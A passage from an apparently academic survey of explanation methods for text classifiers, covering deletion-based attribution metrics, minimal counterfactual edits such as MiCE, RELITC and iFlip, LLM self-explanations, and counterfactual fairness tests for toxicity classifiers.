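Zhou and Shah conclude that people should use the search. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, it makes little sense to design a method on other grounds and hope that it scores well. This choice doesn't arise with classifiers, because an explanation method can calculate its own comprehensiveness before anyone evaluates it, while a classifier doesn't have the correct labels it will be scored against.

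These results could equally mean that the metric is flawed. A measure often becomes less informative once people optimise for it, and the best-scoring ranking might exploit quirks of the classifier without reflecting how it normally works. To look for signs of this, Zhou and Shah randomly shuffled the rankings to different degrees, expecting a ranking built on quirks to lose quality quickly. The search's rankings lost quality only slightly faster than the others and stayed ahead. The search also did well on most of the other deletion metrics they tried.

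Those checks all run the same classifier on texts with missing words, so the search's scores may partly reflect how the classifier reacts to gaps. Hase and colleagues found that such reactions can account for a good part of a comprehensiveness score. The planted-word test is better evidence because its correct answers don't depend on any deletion metric, so the search could not optimise for it. The search lost its clear lead over LIME on this test, with both finding 79 per cent of the planted words on average across six versions. SHAP found 77 per cent, leave-one-out 72 per cent, the gradient norm 65 per cent and integrated gradients 62 per cent.

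The search therefore seems reasonable to use for questions about deletion, such as which words someone would have to remove to get a post through a filter. Its high Δ is not evidence that it describes the classifier more faithfully than LIME does. It also returns only a ranking, so it can't show whether "gay" matters nearly as much as an insult or hardly at all.

Zhou and Shah prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation. This avoids the circularity, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation shows.

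### Changing the label with fluent edits

Another way to avoid gaps is to replace the top-ranked words with new text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this with a second language model, the editor, which they trained to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. They mask the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, and the editor fills them in to fit the classifier's second-choice label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10 per cent, stopping at 50 per cent. With a better attribution, the prediction should change after fewer tokens are replaced.

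The table shows the percentage of texts whose label changed, for the trained and the prompted version of Gemma. The percentages are based on 200 texts per dataset and averaged over three editors.

| Words chosen by | Trained: film sentences | Trained: film reviews | Trained: news | Prompted: film sentences | Prompted: film reviews | Prompted: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 67.8 | 74.6 | 19.2 | 33.0 | 39.2 | 13.3 |
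| Leave-one-out | 53.5 | 58.7 | 23.8 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 18.2 |
| Gradient × input | 32.0 | 51.3 | 21.8 | 26.7 | 45.7 | 18.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 19.8 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 23.7 | 45.3 | 16.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 20.7 | 31.8 | 16.7 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 |
| Random choice | 21.5 | 35.7 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 38.7 | 18.8 |

For the trained model, the gradient norm was clearly best on film sentences and reviews, followed by leave-one-out. On news topics, leave-one-out was slightly ahead. For the prompted model, most differences were small, and no method consistently beat a random choice on news.

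Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than chance for the trained model. This may be due more to the settings than to the methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged the gradient over only five points, and KernelSHAP depends heavily on the number of altered texts. Both methods also did badly in the trigger-word test, which used the same software library.

The gradient norm's success is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Shah, who found it worse than every other method except random scores at choosing words to delete. A likely reason is that editing and deletion call for different words. The gradient norm measures how much the output could change if a word were replaced, which is what an editor needs, while deletion tests measure how well a method finds the words that currently support the label.

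The editing test also has this weakness. Someone could turn a harmless post into a toxic one by putting "idiot" in almost any position, so a successful edit is weak evidence of what the classifier relied on before the edit. With the largest editor and the prompted model, the label of a film review changed 55.5 per cent of the time even when the masked words were chosen at random. The results would be easier to interpret if researchers separately reported edits that have to remove evidence, such as those that turn a toxic post into a harmless one.

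Fluent edits solve the problem of abnormal inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh count a text as abnormal if the model gives it a lower likelihood than it gives 99 per cent of the original texts. The figures below are for film sentences and the prompted model.

| Words chosen by | Deleted | Replaced with a mask token | Rewritten by an editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 19.9% | 94.8% | 1.4–8.3% |
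| Leave-one-out | 32.8% | 93.3% | 1.3–10.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 81.4% | 98.5% | 1.7–6.4% |

For the trained model, the share of abnormal texts was at most 2.3 per cent with any of these changes.

The deletion column suggests that deletion tests can be unfair to some attribution methods when the model is only prompted. Deleting the words chosen by KernelSHAP produced four times as many abnormal texts as deleting those chosen by the gradient norm. If a model is more likely to change its answer when the text is abnormal, a method could score well by choosing words whose removal makes the text abnormal, even if those words don't matter to the model's decision.

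### Random deletion as a control

A safeguard that takes less computation is to compare each deletion with a random deletion of the same size from the same text. *J-Miner* does this to test the words its rules pick out. Both edited texts have the same number of gaps, so the comparison removes much of the effect of the gaps.

Across six tasks, the targeted deletions moved the output in the direction the rules predicted an average of 12.45 percentage points more often than the random deletions did.

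| Task | Targeted deletion | Random deletion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 73.8% | 59.2% | 14.6 |
| Sarcasm | 68.4% | 61.7% | 6.7 |
| Toxicity | 59.4% | 37.9% | 21.5 |

The explanations for toxicity were the most informative of the six sets. The explanations for sarcasm look better only if you ignore the middle column, because random deletion did nearly as well as targeted deletion on sarcasm. In one toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" lowered the log-odds from 7.00 to −6.13 and changed the label, while deleting two random words, "won" and "best", did not change it.

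The words in *J-Miner* come from the network's internal activity, but the same control, deleting an equal number of random words, works for any attribution method. The toxicity figures cover only 219 of 600 test comments, because the others had no active evidence in the rules or failed another requirement, such as losing fewer than half their words to the deletion. Deleting random words may damage a sentence more or less than deleting targeted ones, so it would be better to match them by word type as well as by number.

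Beating random deletion is also a weak test. In the example sentence, deleting two random words lowers the probability by 0.08 on average. Leave-one-out ranks "gay" first, with six words tied for second, and deleting "gay" and any one of those six lowers the probability by 0.19. Deleting the two insults instead lowers it by 0.55.

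## How are erased words turned into minimal edits of the text?

Deleting both insults from the example sentence removes the toxic label, but it leaves "My gay neighbour is a", which nobody would post. The user learns which words to take out, but not what to write instead. Deletion also explains little about harmless texts. No deletion makes the invented classifier call "My neighbour is a doctor" toxic, but replacing "a doctor" with "an idiot" raises the probability of the toxic label from 0.119 to 0.731.

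A counterfactual edit is a changed version of a text, as close as possible to the original, that someone makes to see whether the prediction changes. Finding the best one means solving

minimise d(x, x′) such that label(x′) = y′

where x is the original text, x′ the edited one, d the distance between them and y′ the label one wants.

With more than two labels, the best edit depends on y′. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a question that asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". Removing "not" would change the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" would change it to "in the laundry hamper". A single ranking of the question's words can't show which word to edit for each new answer.

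### Mask, fill and check

Many methods build such edits from an attribution and a language model.

1. Rank the words by how much they matter to the classifier's prediction.
2. Replace the top-ranked words with gaps.
3. Have a language model fill the gaps with words that suit the other label.
4. Run the classifier on the new text.
5. Try fewer gaps if the label changed and more gaps if it didn't.

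In the example, Shapley values rank the two insults highest. Masking them gives "My gay neighbour is a ___ ___", and a language model used to fill the blanks for the label "not toxic" might write "kind man". The probability of "toxic" falls to 0.378 and the label changes. Masking only one insult would not be enough to change the label.

Input marginalization also fills gaps with a language model's guesses, but it doesn't steer them towards a label, so they could include more insults.

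### How MiCE makes an edit

Ross and colleagues' method, MiCE, uses T5, a language model that can fill gaps, as its editor. The classifier stays fixed.

The editor is trained on texts from the classifier's training data. The tokens in each text are ranked by the size of the gradient, the top 20 to 55 per cent are masked, and the text's label is put in front. The editor learns to restore the missing words, and so learns which words go with which label. At editing time, the other label is put in front instead. Neighbouring masked tokens form a single gap, so the new wording can be longer or shorter than the old.

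The method then runs a binary search between 0 and 55 per cent for the smallest share of tokens it needs to mask. It starts at 27.5 per cent and samples 15 ways to fill the gaps. If any of them changes the label, it tries 13.75 per cent next, and otherwise 41.25 per cent. After four steps, the remaining range is 3.4 percentage points wide, or about 8 tokens in a 230-token review.

If no edit has changed the prediction to the desired label, a beam search keeps the three edited texts with the highest probability for that label, then masks and fills each of them again. There are at most three rounds.

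Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts on six topics, and multiple-choice questions about a passage. Each cell below gives the share of texts whose label changed, followed by the average edit size, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced as a percentage of the original length.

| Version of the editor | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | Reading questions |
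|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tokens masked by gradient | 100% / 17.3% | 99.2% / 26.1% | 91.5% / 33.1% |
| Trained on tokens masked at random | 100% / 25.7% | 96.8% / 37.8% | 79.9% / 44.0% |
| No extra training | 99.5% / 36.0% | 94.1% / 41.8% | not tested |

On film reviews, even an untrained editor nearly always changed the label, because the search gives it so many attempts. Training roughly halved the size of the edits, but this required the labels. When they were left out of both training and editing, the average edit was 36.9 per cent of the review's length.

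The full version's new texts also read well, scoring between 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means as natural as the original.

An edit of 17.3 per cent means about 40 changes in a review of 230 words, which is a lot for a "minimal" edit. On 76 reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the verdict, their edits were only slightly smaller than MiCE's, averaging 14.9 per cent against 17.9 per cent. MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed, so several quite different small edits can apparently reverse the same review.

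Ross and colleagues admit that their edits are not strictly minimal, which would require that no part of an edit be enough to change the label on its own. Irreducible flipping sets have the same property. In the example, MiCE might produce "My new neighbour is a kind man", even though the label would stay "not toxic" if "gay" were restored. The put-back check that Martens and Provost used for deletions would catch this, but it is harder to apply to a rewritten passage, where restoring one original word may make the sentence ungrammatical.

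They attribute this to the amount of computation the search needs. The first round starts from one text and can take 4 × 15 = 60 filled-in texts and 60 runs of the classifier. Each later round starts from three texts and can take 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 of both, plus three backward passes for the gradients. Three full rounds therefore come to 420 filled-in texts and 420 classifier runs. The average film review took about 15 seconds.

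### Words that were never in the text

One film review in the study praises the acting, the characters and the comedy, and ends with "7/10". When MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", the classifier called the review negative, although almost everything else in it was praise. Ross and colleagues checked whether this was typical by examining the 902 edits that changed at most 5 per cent of a review. Edits towards "negative" removed high ratings far more often than their frequency would predict, and edits towards "positive" did the same with low ratings. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score when a review included one.

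A developer who knows about such a shortcut can also use edits to neutralise it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite only the shortcut feature in several ways, then averages the classifier's predictions over the versions.

Leave-one-out might have found the ratings too, since they were in the reviews. But attributions can only score words that are already in the text, so leave-one-out could not have found the fault that Ross and colleagues planted in another model. In a tenth of the training passages for the reading questions, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer. The resulting model was as accurate on the test questions as the original, at 84 per cent, so the test did not reveal the fault. But 17.2 per cent of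 MiCE's edits for this model inserted the phrase, which is usually an odd addition to a passage.

### Ranking by erasure instead of gradients

Any attribution can be used to choose which words to mask, but redundancy causes problems here too. Leave-one-out ranks "gay" first and gives the other words equal scores, so the first edit might be "My new neighbour is a stupid idiot", which is still labelled toxic. If ties are broken from the left, the whole sentence has to be masked before both insults are gone, whereas Shapley values require only two gaps.

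Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, tried such a swap on real classifiers. Their method, RELITC, follows the same plan as MiCE, but BERT fills the gaps one at a time, starting where its prediction is most certain. RELITC normally ranks words by integrated gradients. When they used SHAP instead on 100 Yelp reviews, the share of masked words fell from 17.2 to 9.3 per cent and the size of the edit from 11.9 to 8.4 per cent. On three other datasets the results were about the same. SHAP also needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works when the classifier's internals are hidden.

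This doesn't settle which ranking is better, because the gradient norm did much better than KernelSHAP in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editing test. That gap may be due only to KernelSHAP's settings, though.

RELITC changed less of the text than MiCE, on average 12.4 against 23.9 per cent on Yelp and 29.0 against 54.0 per cent on a set of tweets labelled for sexism. But it changed the label less often, in 94 against 99.9 per cent of cases on Yelp and 78 against 98 per cent on the tweets. The average sizes cover only successful edits, so failing on the hard texts can make a method's average look better. Betti and colleagues also compared the methods text by text and counted each failure as a loss. RELITC still made the smaller edit at least 53 per cent of the time on every dataset, a more modest advantage than the averages suggest.

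### Four measures that pull apart

Researchers usually judge edits by four properties. *Validity* is whether the label changes, and the share of texts for which it does is the flip rate. *Distance* is the size of the edit:

distance = words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the original

*Fluency* is how natural the text is. One way to measure it is to mask each token in turn and record how badly a language model predicts it, then compare the two texts:

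fluency = average prediction loss on the edited text / average prediction loss on the original

A value of 1 means that both texts are equally natural. *Content preservation* is how much of the meaning survives. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

content preservation = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Several edits of the example sentence show how these properties conflict.

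| Edited text | Words changed | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| My gay neighbour is a stupid man | 1 of 7 | 0.924 |
| My gay neighbour is a | 2 of 7 | 0.378 |
| My gay neighbour is a kind man | 2 of 7 | 0.378 |
| My gay neighbour is a total moron | 2 of 7 | 0.378 |
| My new neighbour is a kind man | 3 of 7 | 0.119 |

The smallest edit is not valid. The three edits with two changes are equally valid and equally close to the original, and only fluency counts against the broken one. Content preservation would probably favour "total moron", which means almost the same as the original, but it gets through only because the classifier has no term for "moron". That edit doesn't help a user who wants to be polite, but it does help a developer find gaps in the filter. It could also help someone get abuse past the filter, a misuse Ross and colleagues warn about.

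In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), an edit is valid only if it changes the label and the classifier's confidence in the new label exceeds a threshold. If that threshold were 0.8, only the last edit in the table would be valid, and it is the only one that replaces "gay". The choice of threshold therefore affects what an edit reveals, as it does for flipping sets.

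Human edits can even score worst on these measures. Betti and colleagues compared RELITC's edits with human rewrites of Yelp sentences that averaged eight words. People changed 59 per cent of the words and flipped the classifier's label in 77 per cent of cases. RELITC changed 15 per cent of the words and flipped the label in 97 per cent. It also scored better on fluency and content preservation. Betti and colleagues rightly conclude that the machine's edits better meet the definition of a counterfactual. But none of the four measures gives credit for rewriting most of a short review, which is apparently how people prefer to reverse its verdict.

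Fluency scores can be misleading when the same language model fills the gaps and evaluates the result. BERT without extra training scored 0.89 on offensive tweets, which would mean its edits were more natural than the original tweets. Betti and colleagues attribute this to BERT having supplied the words.

### Asking a language model for the whole edit

A large language model can edit a text from a prompt, without masks or a specially trained editor. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) introduces FIZLE, which prompts the model in one of two ways. The direct method requests minimal changes that would turn one label into another. The two-step method has the model first name the important words, then change as few of them as possible.

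In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared FIZLE with older methods that use the classifier's gradients to choose substitute words. The older methods were good at changing a BERT classifier's label. FIZLE's language model wrote more natural text but often failed to change the label. It had to guess which words would change the label, while the older methods could measure this using the gradients.

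The two-step prompt can also list words that are not in the text. When *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) used it on news articles with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's list included such words 64.5 per cent of the time. *FitCF* replaced the list with the top-ranked words from an attribution. With SHAP, the share of changed labels rose from 93.5 to 98.0 per cent, and the average edit shrank from 61 to 27 per cent of the article's length. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of changed labels rose from 21.5 to 25.0 per cent, but the average edit grew from 22 to 74 per cent of the article's length.

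This is not a very clean test of attribution, because the scores explained a BERT classifier, but the language model that wrote the edits also determined whether the label had changed. A word that affects BERT's prediction may not affect Llama's or Qwen's.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, used the same BERT classifier for both purposes. They compared three approaches:

- FIZLE's direct prompt.
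- CGG, a method from Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, which adds the top-ranked 25 per cent of words to the prompt.
- Their own method, iFlip, which checks each edit with the classifier and asks the language model to revise it if the label hasn't changed.

The table shows the share of changed labels and content preservation, averaged over three language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The iFlip column is for the version in which the language model comments on its own failed edits.

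| Texts | Direct prompt | Prompt with attributed words | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 73% / 0.78 | 88% / 0.86 | 99% / 0.87 |
| News topics | 30% / 0.72 | 47% / 0.59 | 79% / 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs (second sentence edited) | 49% / 0.91 | 27% / 0.94 | 73% / 0.89 |

For film reviews, using attributed words changed more labels and kept the edits closer to the original, although the largest model changed slightly more labels without them. For news, using them changed more labels but preserved less of the article, which is hard to avoid when a sports story has to become a business story. For sentence pairs, using them kept the edits close to the original but nearly halved the success rate at changing the label. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the two relate, so replacing a few important words is often not enough.

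Most of iFlip's gain comes from checking and trying again. On news topics, the 7-billion-parameter model changed 31 per cent of labels with the direct prompt and 74 per cent with repeated attempts without feedback. Giving it SHAP's top-ranked words as feedback raised this to 80 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for randomly chosen words.

Pointing the model to the words that attribution ranked highest, instead of lowest, raised the success rate by only about 1 per cent but reduced the editing by 11 per cent. Attribution may have had only a small effect because a prompted model can ignore the list of words, and Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that it often rephrased whole sentences. In MiCE, each round of filling can change only the masked words. Someone who needs a small edit therefore still has good reason to use masks, even if a large language model fills them.

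### Models that edit their own inputs

A language model used as a classifier can also write an edit meant to change its own answer. This tests whether the model can predict its own behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether the edit is the smallest possible because there are so many ways to rewrite a text.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using small tables of data written out in words. In one task, seven models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the one closest to the original that changed the model's answer.

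When language models were asked simply for a counterfactual, their edits nearly always worked but were larger than necessary. On house prices, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset, at 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46 per cent of the cases where it had to reach a price above $1.5 million. Only 2.9 per cent of all edits were the smallest possible. When the models were asked for the smallest change, that share rose to 14.9 per cent, but many edits were too small to work. On the income task, the share that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures, since 91 per cent of the failed edits by one Llama model still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

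Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a more encouraging pattern in ordinary text. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points. They treat this share as a measure of faithfulness, which seems too generous. Any competent classifier will change its answer if "terrible" becomes "wonderful" throughout a review, so a larger model may just be better at writing a clearly positive text. Size correlated much less with how close the edits stayed to the original (0.32) than with the share that changed the answer (0.87).

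Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages people had marked, but they changed the answer less often. Readers would probably find these edits more convincing, although they reflected the model's behavior less accurately.

Tan and colleagues reversed the order, using an edit to help a model identify its important words. In one version, the model writes an edit and, if the edit changes its answer, compares the two texts and lists the words that mattered. To score the list, the researchers mask those words, have the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and check whether its answer changes. The decision changing rate is the share of texts for which the answer changes.

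On film-review sentences, GPT-4o's rate for a single word was 0.69 when it compared the two texts first and 0.62 when it named the word directly. On short Amazon reviews, the two approaches were nearly equal. Each dataset had only 100 texts, so the difference on film reviews amounts to seven sentences. The study also does not compare these results with randomly chosen words, so it is hard to know how much of a rate like 0.69 comes from a good choice of word and how much from GPT-4o's skill at filling gaps.

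## What do erasure and minimal edits show about unfair treatment?

Most of the edits so far were meant to change a classifier's answer, but an edit can also test whether the answer stays the same when it should. If a filter blocks a harmless post about a gay neighbour but accepts the same post about a straight one, it is treating people differently because of a word that has nothing to do with toxicity.

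### Swapping one identity word

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) asked how a prediction would change if the text mentioned a different group. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 0.98 probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 0.02 probability. The score was 0.46 when the group was "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish" and 0.04 for "Christian".

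They call their requirement counterfactual token fairness. Swapping one identity term for another should leave the prediction nearly unchanged:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

To get Φ(x), one takes every pair of terms from a list of identity terms and exchanges the two wherever they occur in x. The tolerance ε is the largest difference one is willing to accept. To measure how far a classifier falls short on one text, Garg and colleagues average the differences:

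gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|

In the invented classifier, "straight" has a weight of 0, so swapping it for "gay" has these effects.

| Text | Probability with "gay" | Probability with "straight" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| My ___ neighbour is a stupid idiot | 0.924 | 0.731 | 0.19 |
| My ___ neighbour is kind | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.26 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, neither swap changes the label, so a test that counts only changed labels would find nothing wrong. But a platform with a cut-off of 0.3 would block the kind sentence about the gay neighbour and accept the one about the straight neighbour.

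These gaps equal the leave-one-out scores for "gay", but only because "straight" has no weight. If "straight" also added 1.5 points, the swap would change nothing and the classifier would pass the test. But erasing either word would still lower the probability of the first sentence by 0.19. A swap compares one group with another, while erasure compares mentioning a group with not mentioning it, so an auditor should run both.

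### Training a classifier to pass the test

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three ways to reduce the gap for 35 identity terms. *Blindness* replaces all the terms with one special token. *Augmentation* adds swapped copies of the training texts and gives them the original labels. *Logit pairing* adds a penalty for different outputs on a text and a swapped copy:

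loss = usual loss + λ · Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the log-odds, x′ is a randomly chosen swapped copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gaps below are for harmless comments of at most ten tokens from a different forum.

| Method | Gap, the 35 terms | Gap, terms left out of training | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
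| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness removes the gap between the two sentences, but it makes the classifier wrongly label both toxic at a cut-off of 0.5. It also fails for words missing from the list, such as "Christian". "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16, while the versions with "Muslim" and "Jewish" scored 0.61.

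Logit pairing looks much better on these sentences, and none of the remedies noticeably reduced the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones. But the strongest version missed more toxic comments. Among toxic comments with identity terms, it misclassified 83 that the original classifier had got right, and correctly classified only 20 that the original had got wrong.

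### When a swap changes the right answer

One of the researchers read those 83 comments and judged that swapping the identity term would change the correct label in 27. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but replacing "gay" with "straight" makes it harmless. A classifier that must give both sentences the same score will either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal predictions for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

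As a partial solution, they concentrate on comments that people have labelled harmless. A comment that is harmless about one group will probably be harmless about most others, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic because of the group it names. There are exceptions, such as when "white power" replaces "black power" in a harmless comment.

They also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments during training, so that the classifier could still treat asymmetric pairs differently. But the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned nearly the same embedding for all the identity terms. Someone therefore has to decide which swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and it is hard to train a network to ignore only those swaps.

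### Two classifiers to erase words from

Erasure can help with a fairness test in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both involve removing identity words.

One can erase words from the input of the classifier under test, as in the earlier examples, to see whether it relies on them.

One can also erase words from the input of a second classifier, trained to predict which group a text mentions. The words to edit are those whose removal stops this classifier from recognising the group. This does not measure toxicity, but it can find references to the group that a simple swap would miss.

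Take "My gay neighbour and his husband are kind." Swapping "gay" for "straight" gives a sentence that contradicts itself. Suppose a second invented classifier predicts whether a text mentions a gay person:

log-odds = −3 + 5·max([gay], [his husband])

The bracket for "his husband" equals 1 only if both words are present. Deleting any single word leaves the full sentence's probability at 0.881, so leave-one-out finds nothing to edit. Backward selection with a threshold of 0.5 finds "his husband" on its first pass and "gay" on its second. Erasing all three words lowers the probability to 0.047. A language model could then fill the gaps to make "My straight neighbour and his wife are kind". The toxicity classifier gives 0.378 for the original sentence and 0.119 for the edited one.

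This use of greedy erasure is a constructed example, not an established system. The nearest published method is in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* (2022), which trains a classifier to tell biased texts from neutral ones, scores each word with LIME, and masks the words that score above a threshold. LIME should also handle the two clues in the example, as it does the two insults.

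The second classifier can also make mistakes. If it had learned that "kind" often appears in posts about gay people, the procedure might replace "kind" too, and a change in the toxicity score would no longer be evidence of how the toxicity classifier treats the group.

### Word lists and their replacements

The usual way to find identity words is to look them up in a list of pairs such as "he" and "she". *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) gives two examples of the errors this can cause. In one biography, a list changed "received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another, the list changed "her" to "his" but left "herself" as it was.

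Changing one word at a time causes further errors when a text refers to a group more than once. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) therefore swaps several words together, so that "She is going to church" also becomes "He is going to temple". Lohia measures success by the share of texts for which at least one swapped version gets a different label. But trying more versions can only raise that share, so a higher figure doesn't by itself mean a better test.

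Lohia also replaces words that LIME or Anchors identifies as important with their opposites. "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman". If a toxicity classifier's output changes, the reason may well be "rude", so this edit can't show that race or gender made the difference.

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, have a 137-billion-parameter language model produce the whole rewrite. They give it an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims" and collect up to 16 attempts. They discard attempts that differ too much from the original, and use a second classifier to check whether each attempt still refers to the group. People then judge the best remaining attempt.

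They compared this with deleting words on a list, swapping religious words for Christian ones, and using Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model. The table gives results for 200 harmless comments that mention Islam. A good edit is fluent, no longer refers to the group, keeps the right label, and stays reasonably close to the original meaning.

| Method | Fluent | No reference to the group | Good edits |
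|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Swapping | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The word list did much better here, but its advantage largely disappeared on other topics. For comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, both methods produced good edits between a third and a half of the time. The language model's main weakness was the automatic ranking. In about half of the 200 failures that the researchers re-examined, a plausible rewrite appeared lower in the ranking.

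The rewrites can remove references that a list would probably miss. In a comment about guns, the model changed "JPFO", short for Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership, to "the NRA". Swapping words can also leave a reference behind even when the list has no errors. People rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless the subject is transgender athletes, so replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" doesn't really change the topic.

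Fryer and colleagues ran the good edits through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. For the comments about Islam, swapping lowered the score by 0.08 on average, language-model edits by 0.15 and deletion by 0.17. They suspect the classifier may treat all religions as similarly toxic. A swap from Islam to Christianity would hide this, just as swapping "gay" for "straight" hides the effect when both words add 1.5 points. However, each average covers a different set of comments because the methods succeeded on different ones, and deletion worked mainly on the easy ones.

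FairFlow is designed to produce fluent edits without a large model or a handmade list. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". The system trains a small classifier on the embeddings of these two words in many contexts, then uses it to find other gendered words by keeping those whose probability exceeds a threshold. This is the second-classifier idea without erasure, since the classifier scores each word's embedding directly. Another network generates a counterpart for each word. After swapping the words, the system masks any that look out of place, uses a language model to replace them, and trains a final model on the corrected pairs.

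On online comments, FairFlow's edits were more fluent than those from an existing handmade word list, but they changed the apparent gender less reliably (71 against 79 per cent). Tokpo and Calders trained toxicity classifiers with the edits as extra data. Without the edits, the true positive rates for comments about men and women differed by 0.120. This gap fell to 0.010 with the word list's edits, 0.040 with FairFlow's, and 0.005 when they used the word list and added only FairFlow's correction step. Correcting the grammar therefore seems to help, while finding the words automatically saves work but leaves a larger gap. The tests covered only two genders, in English.

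### Necessity and sufficiency of identity words

A swap test gives one number for each pair of texts, and that number doesn't show what kind of mistake the classifier will make. Balkır and colleagues get more detail by separately measuring how necessary and how sufficient an identity word is for a "hateful" label.

Necessity tests mask random sets of words that include the identity word, fill the gaps, and measure how often the label changes. Sufficiency tests mask sets that leave the identity word in place and measure how often the hateful label remains. Necessity tests get more weight when they replace few words, and sufficiency tests get more weight when they keep few. The language model that fills the gaps is trained only on harmless comments, because otherwise it might write something hateful around the word "Muslims", and a good classifier would then be right to keep the label.

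They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using one version of each dataset for hate speech and another for abuse in general. They calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers. They compared these scores with the classifiers' errors on other sentences in the suite, such as "I live with two Muslims" or "I love women". The false positives below are harmless sentences like these that the classifier flagged.

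| Classifier | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": false positives | "women": sufficiency | "women": false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 78% | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 78% | 0.34 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 78% | 0.21 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 22% | 0.43 | 31% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 82% | 0.71 | 36% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 96% | 0.64 | 42% |

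Classifiers with high sufficiency for a group's name also tend to have more false positives on harmless mentions of that group. Five of the six classifiers flagged most of the friendly or neutral sentences about Muslims. The match is not exact, since the two Vidgen classifiers have the same sufficiency for "Muslims" but their false positive rates differ by 14 points.

Low necessity indicates a different error, in which the classifier reacts to hostile language regardless of its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both words (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"). It flagged 72 per cent of abusive sentences about individuals and 37 per cent of hostile sentences about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier, with necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none of either. An abuse classifier should flag abuse of individuals,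 although a hate-speech classifier should not, and neither should flag hostility towards objects.

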